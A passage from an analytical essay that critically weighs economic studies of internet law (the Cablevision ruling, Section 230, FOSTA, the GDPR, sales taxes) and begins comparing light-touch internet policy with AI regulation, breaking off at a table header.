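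Cloud companies also store customers' files on remote servers, and some of those files are copies of songs and films. If Cablevision had broken the law by storing what its customers chose to record, a storage start-up might have broken it too. Venture capitalists had reason to fear being sued themselves, because record companies had sued Napster's investors as well as Napster. Those investors settled in 2006 and 2007 for an estimated total of more than $100 million. In the two days around the appeal ruling, shares in 25 listed companies with cloud businesses rose 1.2% to 1.4% more than expected from the overall market's movement, so the ruling was probably unexpected good news for them.

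Wizzgo, a French company, launched an online recorder for broadcast television in May 2008. A Paris court ruled against it that November and ordered it to pay more than €440,000, and the company shut down. German courts disagreed from 2006 onwards about two similar services, Shift.tv and Save.tv. Both stayed open, but broadcasters could refuse them the licences they needed.

### What Lerner and Rafert estimated

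Lerner and Rafert collected data on venture capital investments in 243 cloud companies from a commercial database. For each quarter from 2006 to 2010, they calculated the share of all venture investment in information technology that went to cloud companies, separately for the United States and the European Union, which gave them 40 observations. They used shares because the total amount of venture capital swings widely for unrelated reasons.

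| Cloud companies' share of IT venture capital | Before the ruling | After the ruling | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.18% | 6.34% | 3.16 |
| European Union | 1.17% | 1.76% | 0.59 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 3.16 − 0.59 = 2.57 percentage points. This comes to about $730 million over two and a half years when applied to all American venture investment in IT, or $728 million after controlling for economic growth and broadband use. Lerner and Rafert got about $1.3 billion when they used dollar amounts instead of shares.

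For the European rulings, they compared France and Germany with the rest of the EU and estimated that the rulings reduced cloud investment by $2.0 million a quarter in France and $0.5 million in Germany. But their database has no venture investment in French cloud companies between 2006 and 2008, or in German ones between 2004 and 2008. French investment rose after the Wizzgo ruling, to about $0.45 million a quarter. The estimated decreases therefore reflect growth in the other countries. The rulings may have kept French and German start-ups from sharing in that growth, but the estimates would be the same if those countries had few cloud start-ups for some other reason.

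An earlier version of the European study produced larger figures. Intellectual Property Watch's *Study Finds EU Copyright Law Harms Investment In Cloud Computing* (2012) reported declines of $4.6 million a quarter in France and $2.8 million in Germany, and equated them to $113–156 million of traditional research spending. It is hard to see how the $4.6 million figure for France could be a literal decline from zero.

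### How far to trust the American result

Lehman Brothers collapsed about six weeks after the Cablevision ruling. Judging from the study's averages, venture investment in American IT fell by more than a quarter between the two periods, while investment in cloud companies rose from $1.31 billion to $1.85 billion. That $0.54 billion rise is smaller than the effect Lerner and Rafert attribute to the ruling, so their estimate implies that cloud investment would have fallen without the ruling.

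Investment could have fallen in a financial crisis, but European cloud investment rose by 27% during the same crisis. If American cloud investment had also grown by 27%, it would have reached $1.66 billion, leaving only about $185 million to attribute to the ruling. Neither calculation is reliable, because European investment rose only from $7.0 million to $8.9 million a quarter, so one ordinary deal could have doubled the growth rate or erased it.

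Cloud computing was also growing quickly. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006, and Microsoft launched its rival service in November 2009. Companies short of cash in a recession had good reason to rent computers instead of buying them. If this growth was strongest in America, the American share would have risen faster even without the ruling. Lerner and Rafert answer that the 2006 launches had little visible effect on venture investment, and that the ruling may have encouraged some of the later launches.

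They also tested the idea by type of company. The ruling should have mattered most to infrastructure companies, which rent out storage and computing power, because customers may keep copyrighted files there. It should have mattered least to companies that sell finished software over the internet. They found statistically significant increases of 1.17 points for infrastructure companies and 0.61 points for companies that provide tools for building software. The increase for software companies was not statistically significant, which they take as support for the idea. But at 0.89 points, it was larger than the increase for tool providers and was only measured less precisely. About a third of the total effect comes from companies that the ruling should hardly have affected.

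Lerner and Rafert also checked a much broader group of internet companies, for which they expected no effect. The American share fell by about 8 points relative to the European share. They conclude that the rise was specific to cloud companies. But this fall is more than three times as large as their main estimate, so American and European shares could evidently diverge widely for reasons unrelated to Cablevision.

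The comparison within the United States is better evidence because companies in all states went through the same crisis and cloud boom. The Second Circuit's decision bound lower courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, although judges elsewhere paid attention to it. After the decision, the odds that a venture deal in those three states involved a cloud company doubled relative to the rest of the country.

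Even so, the three states started from a low base, with odds about a third of those elsewhere, and may have been catching up. Some companies may also have moved because of the ruling. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television, chose New York to benefit from it, but lost in the Supreme Court in 2014. A start-up that opens in New York instead of California increases the measured effect but not the national total.

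The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, helped pay for the research, alongside Harvard Business School and a research network in Toulouse. Intellectual Property Watch's *Less Copyright Liability Found To Boost Cloud Computing Investment* (2011) listed Google and Microsoft, which both sold cloud services, among the association's members. The paper discloses the funding and includes the data that reveal its weaknesses. The ruling probably raised American investment in cloud start-ups, but the increase could easily be a few hundred million dollars rather than $1.3 billion.

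### From $1.3 billion to national growth

Even the top of the range is tiny next to the American economy, which produced about $14.5 trillion a year at the time:

- $1.3 billion ÷ 2.5 years = $0.52 billion a year
- $0.52 billion ÷ $14,500 billion ≈ 0.0036%

The growth gap has been around one percentage point a year. For the ruling to explain even a tenth of a point, each year's extra $0.52 billion of investment would have to add $14.5 billion to annual output. That is about $28 a year for every dollar invested, compared with 10 cents for an ordinary investment with a 10% return.

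Venture capital occasionally produces returns this high. Google raised about $25 million from venture capitalists in 1999 and had revenue of more than $29 billion in 2010. If the extra money paid for one company on that scale, the return would be high enough, but nobody has traced such a company to the Cablevision ruling. The effect could also be larger than the venture figures suggest if the ruling encouraged big companies to build data centres, which Lerner and Rafert could not observe, or if cheap cloud services made many other businesses more productive. Section 230 covers far more kinds of lawsuit than one decision about stored copies, so its effect may be many times greater.

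However, venture funds have a limited amount to invest, so a rise in the cloud's share of IT investment could come entirely at the expense of other start-ups. Lerner and Rafert say they cannot judge the overall effect on welfare, which also depends on what happened to the people who make films and music.

### Why Section 230 has no such study

Section 230 took effect in every state on the same day in February 1996, so researchers cannot compare states with and without the law, as Lerner and Rafert could compare New York with California. The 1997 appeals court decision in *Zeran* was binding in only a few states, but most other courts followed it. A website's readers live everywhere, so it could face a libel suit almost anywhere, and no group of companies stayed under the old rule.

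The date of the change is also a problem, because a difference-in-differences study needs several years of earlier data, and there were hardly any internet companies to count in 1993.

It is also unclear what rules platforms would have faced without Section 230. American courts had treated CompuServe and Prodigy differently, and neither ruling was binding nationwide. Zaher (2021) examined 181 federal rulings in *26 Words*, a University of Chicago undergraduate thesis, and described Section 230 as a "procedural fast lane". On this view, platforms would often have won anyway on constitutional free-speech grounds, but more slowly and at greater cost. If that is right, the law mostly saved legal fees and its economic effect may be modest, but the effect could have been very large if courts would otherwise have followed the Prodigy ruling.

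The best remaining comparison comes from Section 230's exclusion of copyright, but it is rough because most sites that host users' material face both libel and copyright claims.

Scholars and advocates have nonetheless been confident about Section 230's effect. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (2023) calls it an "astounding success" that helped fuel the internet's growth into the 2000s. The Cato Institute (2026) wrote that countless websites had "prospered as a result". Masnick observed in 2019 that hardly anyone had formally collected economic evidence for such claims. No causal study of the law's effect on investment or growth appears to have been published between 2024 and 2026.

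### The 2018 exception

Congress has significantly narrowed Section 230 once. The Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), which President Trump signed on 11 April 2018, lets victims and state prosecutors pursue sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. It also made it a federal crime to run a site with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

FOSTA's main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site that carried most American advertisements for commercial sex. The Justice Department seized Backpage on 6 April, five days before FOSTA became law, under older criminal statutes that Section 230 had never blocked, so the site's closure was not a response to FOSTA. The other big venue, Craigslist, closed its American personals section on 23 March, two days after the Senate passed the bill and probably in response to it.

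In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher studied the effect of losing both sites at once. The closures affected every city, so the economists compared 153 cities by how many sex advertisements the two sites had carried per 100,000 residents. They tested whether outcomes changed more in cities with more advertisements per resident, and found no effect on reported trafficking cases, prostitution arrests, killings of women or rapes.

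The economists' explanation is that the market moved to other sites. Total advertising returned to nearly its old level within six months, spread over more sites. Visits to the ten leading sites recovered to about half their previous level after one month and to 64% after six. Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, notes that much of the advertising went to offshore sites that could still reach American customers. Goldman, a law professor, has long defended Section 230, but here he was reporting the economists' finding.

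These results are limited because police and charities find only some trafficking cases, and the crime statistics cover all women rather than those who sell sex. Zeng and colleagues also state that they did not evaluate FOSTA as a whole. *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, an unfinished draft by some of the same researchers (Zeng, Chen and colleagues), points to a possible benefit. Prices for the sellers whom customers described as youngest rose by 7% to 17% relative to others, which the researchers interpret as a sign that fewer minors were on sale. This is weak evidence for now, because the ages are guesses and higher prices could also mean that sellers charged more for taking greater risks.

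Prosecutors and victims have seldom used the new law. According to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the congressional audit agency GAO, the Justice Department had brought one case under the new crime by March 2021, and no victim had won damages under that part of the law. Prosecutors said older statutes worked well enough. GAO also found that many operators had moved their sites overseas, which made evidence harder to collect. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group that supported the law, agrees in *Lessons Learned from FOSTA-SESTA* that it has failed, but blames courts for reading it too narrowly.

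Sites with little connection to trafficking also changed what they offered. Brookings' *The Politics of Section 230 Reform* reports that a wide range of companies closed or restricted services after the law passed. Craigslist gave up ordinary dating advertisements as well as illegal ones, which supports Chander's view that liability makes companies drop features. But nobody has measured the law's effect on investment or the number of start-ups. In *So Many Unanswered Empirical Questions About FOSTA*, Goldman writes that little is known about the law's effects, and cites research suggesting that it made sex workers less safe and less financially secure. In December 2024, Brown (2024) reported in the magazine *Reason* that two members of Congress had reintroduced a bill to have the government study the law's effects.

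### Surveys and industry estimates

Much larger economic figures for safe harbours come from studies that did not observe a change in the law. The best known is a 2017 estimate by the consultancy NERA for a trade group of internet platforms. The Internet Association's *Economic Value of Internet Intermediaries and the Role of Liability Protections* summarised the estimate as a US loss of 4.25 million jobs and nearly half a trillion dollars of GDP over ten years if safe harbours were weakened. The scenario weakened both Section 230 and the copyright rule, as the Internet Association's *Eliminating Internet Safe Harbors Hurts US Economy* explains, so the total does not show the effect of either law alone.

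NERA's estimates of 4.25 million lost jobs and $440 billion in lost GDP over a decade are consistent only if "jobs" means years of work. An average American worker produced roughly $125,000 of output in 2017, so permanently losing 4.25 million jobs would reduce output by more than $500 billion every year. A loss of $440 billion over a decade fits about 425,000 fewer jobs at any one time. The GDP loss is about 0.2% a year, which would be important but is much too small to explain the growth gap. An estimate like this also depends heavily on an assumption about how much business platforms would lose under a law that nobody had tried.

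Oxera, another consultancy, studied start-ups in several countries for Google. The opening summary of its report, *The economic impact of safe harbours on Internet intermediary start-ups* (2015), assumes that liability law affects an intermediary's chance of success, and the study then explores the size of the effect. Oxera was responsible for the conclusions, but it chose the countries with Google. Copenhagen Economics' *Online Intermediaries* (2012), commissioned by a European trade group, aimed to measure the economic contribution of companies that rely on the E-Commerce Directive's protections. The size of an industry is the most that a law could be worth to it, and repeal would have a smaller effect if some companies adapted.

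Other studies rely on surveys of investors. In a 2011 survey by the consultancy Booz & Company, most of the angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, said that stricter copyright liability for sites with user uploads would deter them. *An Economic Case for Section 230* (2019), an article from CCIA's Disruptive Competition Project, cites a poll in which 71% of investors said they would be uncomfortable investing in intermediaries if the protections were weaker. Investors may not act as they say they would, and those who want lighter rules have a reason to exaggerate. Those who avoid one kind of start-up may also put the same money into another.

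The article's most useful figures are the legal costs that the start-up advocacy group Engine collected from lawyers. Dealing with a complaint before it reaches court can easily cost $3,000, and asking a judge to end a suit early costs $15,000 to $150,000. At the upper figure, ten suits a year would cost a small company $1.5 million even if it won them all. These costs support the view that Section 230 matters to start-ups, although the law does not remove the cost of getting a suit dismissed.

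In a comment on a federal proposal to narrow Section 230, Ellig used the NERA and Copia figures to argue that the proposal could shift more than $100 million of investment a year, enough to require a full cost-benefit analysis. He added that extra start-up activity counts as a benefit only if the economy currently has too little of it.

### When immunity is the best rule

Economists can still work out in theory when a safe harbour does more good than harm. *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann 2023; final version in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2024) sets out a model that Grimmelmann built with the economist Pengfei Zhang. In the model, a platform knows how likely a post is to be harmful, but not whether it is. It can leave the post up, take it down, or pay to find out.

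In a made-up example, each post earns the platform $1 and is worth another $3 to everyone else. Checking a post costs $2. A harmful post also does $100 of damage to somebody in one case and $5 in the other. The percentages below are the chance that a post is harmful.

| Injury from a harmful post | Best for society | Platform with full immunity | Platform liable for all harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Keep below 2.1%, check from 2.1% to 50%, delete above 50% | Keep everything | Keep below 1%, delete the rest |
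| $5 | Keep below 80%, delete the rest | Keep everything | Keep below 20%, delete the rest |

Under full liability, the platform deletes too much because it pays for all of the harm but receives only $1 of the $4 benefit. Under immunity, it ignores the harm and keeps too much. Checking a post is never worthwhile for the platform, because the check costs more than the post earns. When the injury is $5, a platform with immunity makes the wrong choice only for posts that are almost certainly harmful, while one with full liability deletes many that are worth keeping. When the injury is $100, a platform with immunity leaves up posts that do far more harm than good. The better law therefore depends on the size of the harm, the value of the posts to other people, and the cost of checking.

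The model also covers compromises between these extremes. According to notes on his symposium talk in Tushnet (2023), *27th Annual BTLJ-BCLT Symposium*, Grimmelmann argued that holding platforms liable after a complaint can turn into full liability. If people can complain without consequence, they complain about everything they dislike, and the complaints don't help the platform tell which posts are harmful. The rule works better if false complaints are penalized. He said American copyright law has such a penalty, but courts have made it nearly useless, and he thought the EU's Digital Services Act did somewhat better.

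Under a negligence rule, a platform is liable for a post that was too likely to be harmful, so regulators have to choose the right threshold. Under conditional immunity, a platform loses all its protection if it causes too much harm in total. Regulators then need to know how many posts fall at each level of risk, and a small mistake can have a large effect because liability jumps at the limit.

The model is deliberately simple and does not include investment or economic growth. Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, asked in her notes what would happen if harmful posts were more profitable than harmless ones. In the example above, a harmful post that earned the platform $10 would make immunity more costly to society, because the platform would have a reason to promote it. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, argue that economics offers a way to hold platforms responsible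 for harm while keeping their benefits. Applying any of this to the 1990s would require estimates of the harm that posts caused, such as the abusive phone calls Zeran received, and productivity statistics leave out that harm.

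## Studies of privacy, tax and other rules

In 2002 the European Union restricted how websites could track people across the web. Member states adopted the restrictions on different dates, and the United States did nothing similar. Economists could therefore compare companies under the new rules with companies outside them, a comparison that has never been possible with Section 230. Studies of privacy law have since provided the best evidence that regulating the internet has real costs.

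### Online advertising after 2003

The Privacy and Electronic Communications Directive required websites to tell visitors about cookies, small files that let a site recognise a returning browser, and to let visitors refuse them. It was stricter about "web bugs", invisible images that report which pages someone reads. Advertisers used both to find, for example, people who had been reading about new cars.

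Goldfarb and Tucker's *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising* (2011) uses 3.3 million survey responses to measure what advertisers lost. A marketing research company had collected the responses on 9,596 campaigns in ten countries between 2001 and 2008. For each campaign, it showed the advertisement to a random half of the target audience and a placebo, usually a charity's advertisement, to the rest, then asked everyone how likely they were to buy the product.

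| Share likely to buy | Saw the placebo | Saw the advertisement | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five EU countries, before the rules | 37.7% | 40.7% | 3.0 |
| Five EU countries, after | 37.5% | 37.7% | 0.2 |
| Five other countries, before | 34.6% | 36.2% | 1.6 |
| Five other countries, after | 36.8% | 38.6% | 1.7 |

Advertisements lost nearly all their effect in the EU countries and kept it elsewhere. Goldfarb and Tucker then compared people within the same campaign, adjusting for age, sex, income and time spent online. They estimated that the rules reduced an effect of 2.6 points by 1.7 points, or 65%. The standard error is 0.7 points, so the data are consistent with a loss of between about a tenth of the effect and all of it.

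The loss in advertising effectiveness depended on the website's location, not the visitor's nationality, which suggests that Europeans had not simply tired of banner advertisements. When Europeans visited websites outside the EU, mostly American ones, the advertisements worked as well as before, and when non-Europeans visited European websites, the advertisements worked less well. The loss was larger on news sites than on travel or parenting sites, whose readers reveal their interests by visiting.

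This supports the light-touch argument better than anything in the comparisons of liability law. American companies told Goldfarb and Tucker that they did not change their tracking for European visitors, so a European website probably earned less from a European reader than an American website could. The rules also came early enough to matter, since Germany had adopted them before the German social network StudiVZ opened in 2005. Bradford counted only two notable European laws on the digital economy before 2010 and did not include this one.

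The study measures what people say they will buy, so it does not show how many European companies failed or never started as a result. The advertisements already had little effect, and they sold for about 0.02 cents per appearance. Advertisers who give up on European banners can also move the money to television or search advertising, which hurts newspaper websites but does much less harm to the economy as a whole.

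### Start-up investment after the GDPR

Six months after the GDPR took effect, *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) gave a first estimate of how the law had affected start-ups. It compared venture deals in 24 EU countries with deals in American states, before and after 25 May 2018. The peer-reviewed version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, extended the data, and a 2025 follow-up separated the deals by who led them.

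| Version | Data | Number of EU deals, relative to US | Money, relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | July 2017 – September 2018 | −17.6% | −39.6% per deal |
| 2021 | January 2014 – April 2019 | −26.1% | −33.8% per deal |
| 2025, US investor leads | 2014–2019 | −20.6% | −13.2% in total |
| 2025, EU investor leads | 2014–2019 | −13.0% (not significant) | −4.5% in total (not significant) |

The pattern of losses is what one would expect if the GDPR caused them. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, deals fell by about 31% for start-ups that rely heavily on data and 30.3% for those under three years old. Companies that sell to consumers lost more than those that sell to businesses. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six, so some of the fall may have been a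 pause while investors waited to learn what the law required.

American investors account for most of the change. In Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, American investors led fewer European deals and more often joined deals led by a European investor. The chance that a deal included investors from both sides of the Atlantic rose by about 37%. In a revised version under the same title, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that depend on data with those that do not. European funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups.

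All these figures are relative to America, which people who quote them often forget. ITIF's *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018), from a Washington think tank, put the fall at more than 50%. The number probably comes from multiplying the two results of the 2018 version:

1 − (0.824 × 0.604) = 50.2%

But the money had not halved. European venture investment kept growing until 2021, more slowly than the comparison with America implied it should.

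The comparison can also exaggerate Europe's loss. Suppose start-ups in Europe and America each get 100 deals a year, and American investors then move ten deals from Europe to America. Europe now has 90 deals and America 110, a ratio of 0.82. A researcher would report an 18% relative fall, though Europe lost only 10% and the combined total did not change. The 2021 version partly addresses this problem by reporting a similar result when Europe is compared with the rest of the world excluding the United States.

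Another possible cause is the boom in American AI investment, which more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 and would also make European data start-ups look worse than American ones. The boom fits the timing less well, because European deals dropped soon after May 2018 and a boom builds up over years. The GDPR very probably cost young European companies some investment in its first year, but it is unclear how much of the loss lasted.

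The economists counted start-up deals and did not measure the effect on national growth, although a press release from the Data Catalyst Institute (DCI), which funded part of the research, had a headline about harm to EU economic growth. The economists' 2018 estimate of the jobs at stake was between 3,604 and 29,819. The top of that range is about one in 7,000 of the people who work in the EU.

A generous calculation gives a larger figure. Venture capital in the EU averaged 0.2% of GDP over the past decade, against 0.7% in the United States. If the GDPR halved that investment, the EU would have invested 0.4% without it, still well below the US share. The missing 0.2% would have to yield 50 cents of output a year for each dollar to add a tenth of a point to annual growth. Ordinary investment yields perhaps 10 cents, but venture capital sometimes yields 50. A tenth of a point is about 6% of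 the 1.7-point growth gap between 2018 and 2025, the only part of the gap that a law taking effect in 2018 could have affected.

### Fewer apps and lost hits

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), the most quoted GDPR study, reports far greater damage. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps disappearing each quarter rose from about 100,000 to 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018. About a third of all apps disappeared around that time, and launches of new apps fell by 47%. The paper's model estimates a long-run loss to consumers of 32% of the benefit they got from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

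The apps that vanished had only 3.3% of total usage, so losing them mattered little, but the apps that were never launched could matter much more. Before the GDPR, about 200,000 apps were launched each quarter, and roughly 5% of them, or 10,000, became hits, reaching 100,000 installations within a year. If a rule halved the number of launches, there would still be 10,000 hits if developers could tell in advance which apps would fail, and 5,000 if nobody could. Janßen and colleagues found that hits fell by 40%, which would leave 6,000. This suggests that the missing apps would have been almost as useful as the ones that were launched.

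All this depends on the GDPR being the cause, and the study's evidence for that is weak. Within a year of the GDPR, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% of apps from developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the law affected apps worldwide, but the rates could also be similar because Google removed apps from its store worldwide.

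According to *Response*, by the University of Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022), Google announced in December 2017 that apps in its Play Store would have to meet a minimum technical standard. It then removed old apps on a large scale for the first time in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 disappeared on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, had about 2 million apps both before and after. Europe also supplied less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, which casts doubt on the claim that the GDPR drove out a third of the world's apps.

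Janßen and colleagues have stronger evidence on new apps. Launches fell by about half in Apple's store as well, which Google's clear-out cannot explain. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was ready. Those answers suggest a real effect, but one much smaller than the headline numbers. Launches in both stores had also begun to fall before the law took effect, perhaps because developers saw it coming or because the market was filling up.

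### Reviews of the GDPR evidence

Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed this literature in *Innovation and the GDPR* (February 2026). They had expected modest effects, but concluded that the GDPR has on balance a significant negative effect on European innovation. They reached this view despite rejecting some of the best-known evidence, including the app study, where they sided with the Oxford critics.

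Martin and von Grafenstein also rejected a study of one global cloud provider's customers, which found that by 2020 European firms stored 26% less data than American ones, relative to earlier trends. The drop was largest among manufacturers, at 40%, and much smaller among software companies, although a privacy law should have affected software companies more. European use of cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022. American use apparently grew even faster, and Martin and von Grafenstein think the AI boom may explain much of the difference.

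Their conclusion rests partly on surveys. The German digital industry association BitKom has asked companies every year whether the GDPR made innovation projects fail or kept them from starting. In 2019, 14% said yes, and since 2020 the figure has been between 56% and 100%. These figures may overstate the GDPR's effect, because companies that dislike a rule have reason to blame it and a trade association chose the question. Economists who analysed a separate German survey found no fall in total innovation up to 2020. Sales of products new to the company rose by 1.8%, while sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%. That small shift away from more original work would matter if it continued for many years.

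Other studies found opposite or small effects. Tracking on European websites dropped sharply in May 2018 and mostly recovered within 18 months. A study of 11 large American financial companies found that those with more European business invested more in AI, possibly because the GDPR had forced them to organize their data. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that a few rich American companies are a poor guide to how the GDPR affects a German machine maker.

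### Untaxed shopping

Light taxation helped online shops, though mostly by taking sales from other shops. In the 1990s, a customer who bought a book online from another state usually paid no sales tax, while the local bookshop had to charge it. *In a World Without Borders* (Goolsbee, 2000) examined the purchases of about 25,000 online users and found that people in places with high sales taxes were more likely to buy online, even compared with others in the same metropolitan area. It estimated that collecting the existing taxes might cut the number of online buyers by up to 24%. The 1998 version also put the fall in online spending at more than 30%.

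The tax break that Goolsbee measured came from the Supreme Court's mail-order ruling, not the Internet Tax Freedom Act, though he supported a temporary moratorium at the time. "You want to let [Internet retail] grow and get started," he told ClickZ in *Sales Tax Would Hurt E-Commerce*.

Later estimates are smaller. *Sales Taxes and Internet Commerce*, which used eBay sales, found that one extra point of state sales tax raised residents' online purchases by just under 2%, or about 13% for a 7% tax. The same extra point cut online purchases from sellers in the buyer's own state, who did have to charge the tax, by 3% to 4%. Baugh, Ben-David and Park found from household spending that purchases from Amazon fell by about 9% when states began to make it collect sales tax in the 2010s, though Amazon kept growing. The tax break may have mattered most when online shops were new, which is how Goolsbee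 defended it.

Americans bought roughly $28 billion of goods online in 2000. If 30% of that depended on the tax break, it came to about $8 billion, or less than 0.1% of GDP, and most of it would otherwise have been spent in ordinary shops. The rule helped Amazon a great deal but added very little to American output, unless Amazon's later efficiency depended on it.

### French companies with 49 employees

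Bradford cites *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021), by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, as evidence on regulation in general. Aghion and Bergeaud also disputed Krugman's price comparisons. The study examines French labour law, which places many duties on a company once it reaches 50 employees, including setting up a works council and a profit-sharing scheme. Companies just below that size therefore have less reason to pursue inventions that would bring in more customers and lead them to hire.

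French companies cluster just under 50 employees, and the share of them that innovate dips there. When demand in their export markets rose, companies just below that threshold increased their patenting less than others. The three economists fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that the rules reduce French innovation by about 5%. This design is more convincing than the GDPR comparisons, because companies with 45 and 35 employees share a country, a currency and an investment climate.

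If growth fell in proportion to innovation, an economy that would have grown by 1.5% a year would lose

0.05 × 1.5 ≈ 0.08 points

which is less than a tenth of the usual estimates of the growth gap. The rules concern employment, so the result says more about Europe's dismissal laws than about its privacy laws. The missing inventions were also mostly minor improvements. The German survey showed the GDPR discouraging more original products, so the two kinds of rule may do different damage.

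### The estimate of 2%

Opponents of deregulation can cite *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026), a London School of Economics discussion paper that attributes roughly 2% of the gap between European and American research spending to the strictness of regulation.

They used 33 countries over 19 years, from 2005 to 2023, and a method that labour economists developed to study wage differences. It has three steps:

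1. Estimate how research spending, as a share of GDP, goes with six factors across all the countries and years.
2. Measure how far the EU and the United States differ on each factor.
3. Multiply the two. The result is the part of the gap that the factor "explains".

| Factor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Industry mix | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
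| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market integration | 8% |
| Strictness of regulation | 1.7% |

The shares add up to about 155%. Tomić and Dragičević attribute this to overlap between the factors, but in a standard split of this kind, the shares and the unexplained part together add up to 100%. The unexplained part here would have to be about minus 55%, and a model that overshoots so badly is a poor basis for a figure as precise as 1.7%.

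The choice of factors is a bigger problem. Public research spending is part of total research spending, so it explains the gap partly by definition. The method also treats venture capital and industry mix as alternatives to regulation, though regulation could affect both. If the GDPR drove American investors away, as Jia and colleagues argue, the method would attribute the effect to venture capital. It would likewise attribute any effect of Section 230 on the number of technology companies to industry mix.

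The measure of strictness is the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers matters such as licensing, state ownership and barriers to entry. It does not cover privacy or liability rules, and the OECD updates it only about every five years. In the 2018 edition, the United States scored as more restrictive than Germany or Spain, contrary to the assumption in the debate. The estimated link between strictness and research spending is slightly positive, but too weak to distinguish from zero. If the link is positive, regulation can help explain the American lead only where the United States is the stricter country.

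Their direct tests of the GDPR gave mixed results. European patents in computer security and cryptography grew by 22.6% after the law, and American ones by 47.4%. When they kept only patents with applicants from several countries, or inventors from at least three, European patents grew by 70.9% and American ones by 44.2%. That filter suits Europe, because partners in Paris and Munich count as international while partners in California and Texas do not. Security is also the field where a privacy law should help patenting, because companies need security tools to comply. A separate comparison with a weighted mix of America and Japan put Europe 4.6 points behind, a gap that chance could easily produce.

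So the 2% figure shows that one broad index is a poor predictor of research spending. It does not rule out a substantial effect from digital rules, and it covers neither productivity nor the years before 2005. Tomić and Dragičević's simpler finding is better supported: European research spending rose from 1.98% to 2.19% of GDP after the GDPR, and the gap with America did not widen any faster than before.

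### Agreement and conflict with the liability studies

In the privacy and liability studies, investors responded quickly to legal risk. Lerner and Rafert found that a favourable copyright ruling increased investment in American cloud companies, and the GDPR studies found that the law reduced investment in European data companies. Both effects were large for a narrow group of young companies but small relative to the whole economy. Both sets of studies also compare Europe with America during an American technology boom, so their estimates could be biased in the same direction.

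The studies conflict over who suffers from regulation. Several of the foreign liability rulings hit American-owned companies, which still beat their local rivals under the same law. But the privacy rules of 2003 and 2004 favoured American websites, because those sites ignored the rules. The GDPR was meant to end this advantage by applying to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever it is based.

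The GDPR applies to both American and European companies when they sell in Europe. American investors probably retreated from European start-ups in particular because an American start-up can spend its first years selling at home, where the GDPR does not apply, while a European one usually cannot. Chander's argument about liability depends on the same assumption.

The GDPR is also relevant to the Cato Institute's complaint about regulatory patchworks. It applied the same text across the EU, yet investors still pulled back. Part of the reason may be that national authorities enforce it differently, but a single rule also does not reassure investors who cannot tell what it requires.

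## How AI resembles the internet economically, and how it differs

Suppose light rules did help American internet companies. To expect the same result from AI, we need to know how the rules helped and whether the same cause is at work in AI.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons shows how this test works. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Inspection works because a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can find and measure. Software is much harder to track, so most scholars who examined the idea warned against copying the agency directly. Some proposed controlling chips, because training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers. This keeps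 the original mechanism, control of a scarce physical input, but imperfectly, because chips give off no radiation and anyone can copy a trained model once its developer releases it.

Hatz argues that analogies can be useful even when the two cases differ a lot, because they supply concepts, offer lessons from past mistakes and make bold proposals easier to discuss. But light-touch advocates want to copy a policy, which requires the cases to be much more alike.

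Two mechanisms in the internet's history have reasonable support. Protection from lawsuits made young companies safer to invest in. Starting a website was cheap, so thousands of people could try ideas without asking permission, which helps when nobody can predict which ideas will succeed. A third mechanism, ordinary companies using computers well, probably explains more of the early growth gap but had little to do with internet law.

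### Where the likeness holds

Like the internet, AI is useful in almost every line of work. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries and found that those who used AI at work used it for four kinds of task on average. Writing messages was the most common, followed by looking up facts and by translating or summarising.

AI's uses are also hard to foresee. Most duties in the EU's AI Act depend on the purpose a developer intends for a system, which, as Bruegel points out, leaves a gap for unexpected uses, such as apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. EU lawmakers had to amend the Act in 2026 to ban these apps. This supports the 1997 Framework's warning that rules written in advance go out of date, but it also shows that a legislature can fix a gap within a couple of years.

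AI services cross borders as easily as websites do. When Bick and colleagues were writing, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and the basic version was free in all the countries they surveyed. Europeans can therefore buy American AI, just as they could use Google, and any gain in output depends mostly on how they use it.

### Who uses AI at work

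| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
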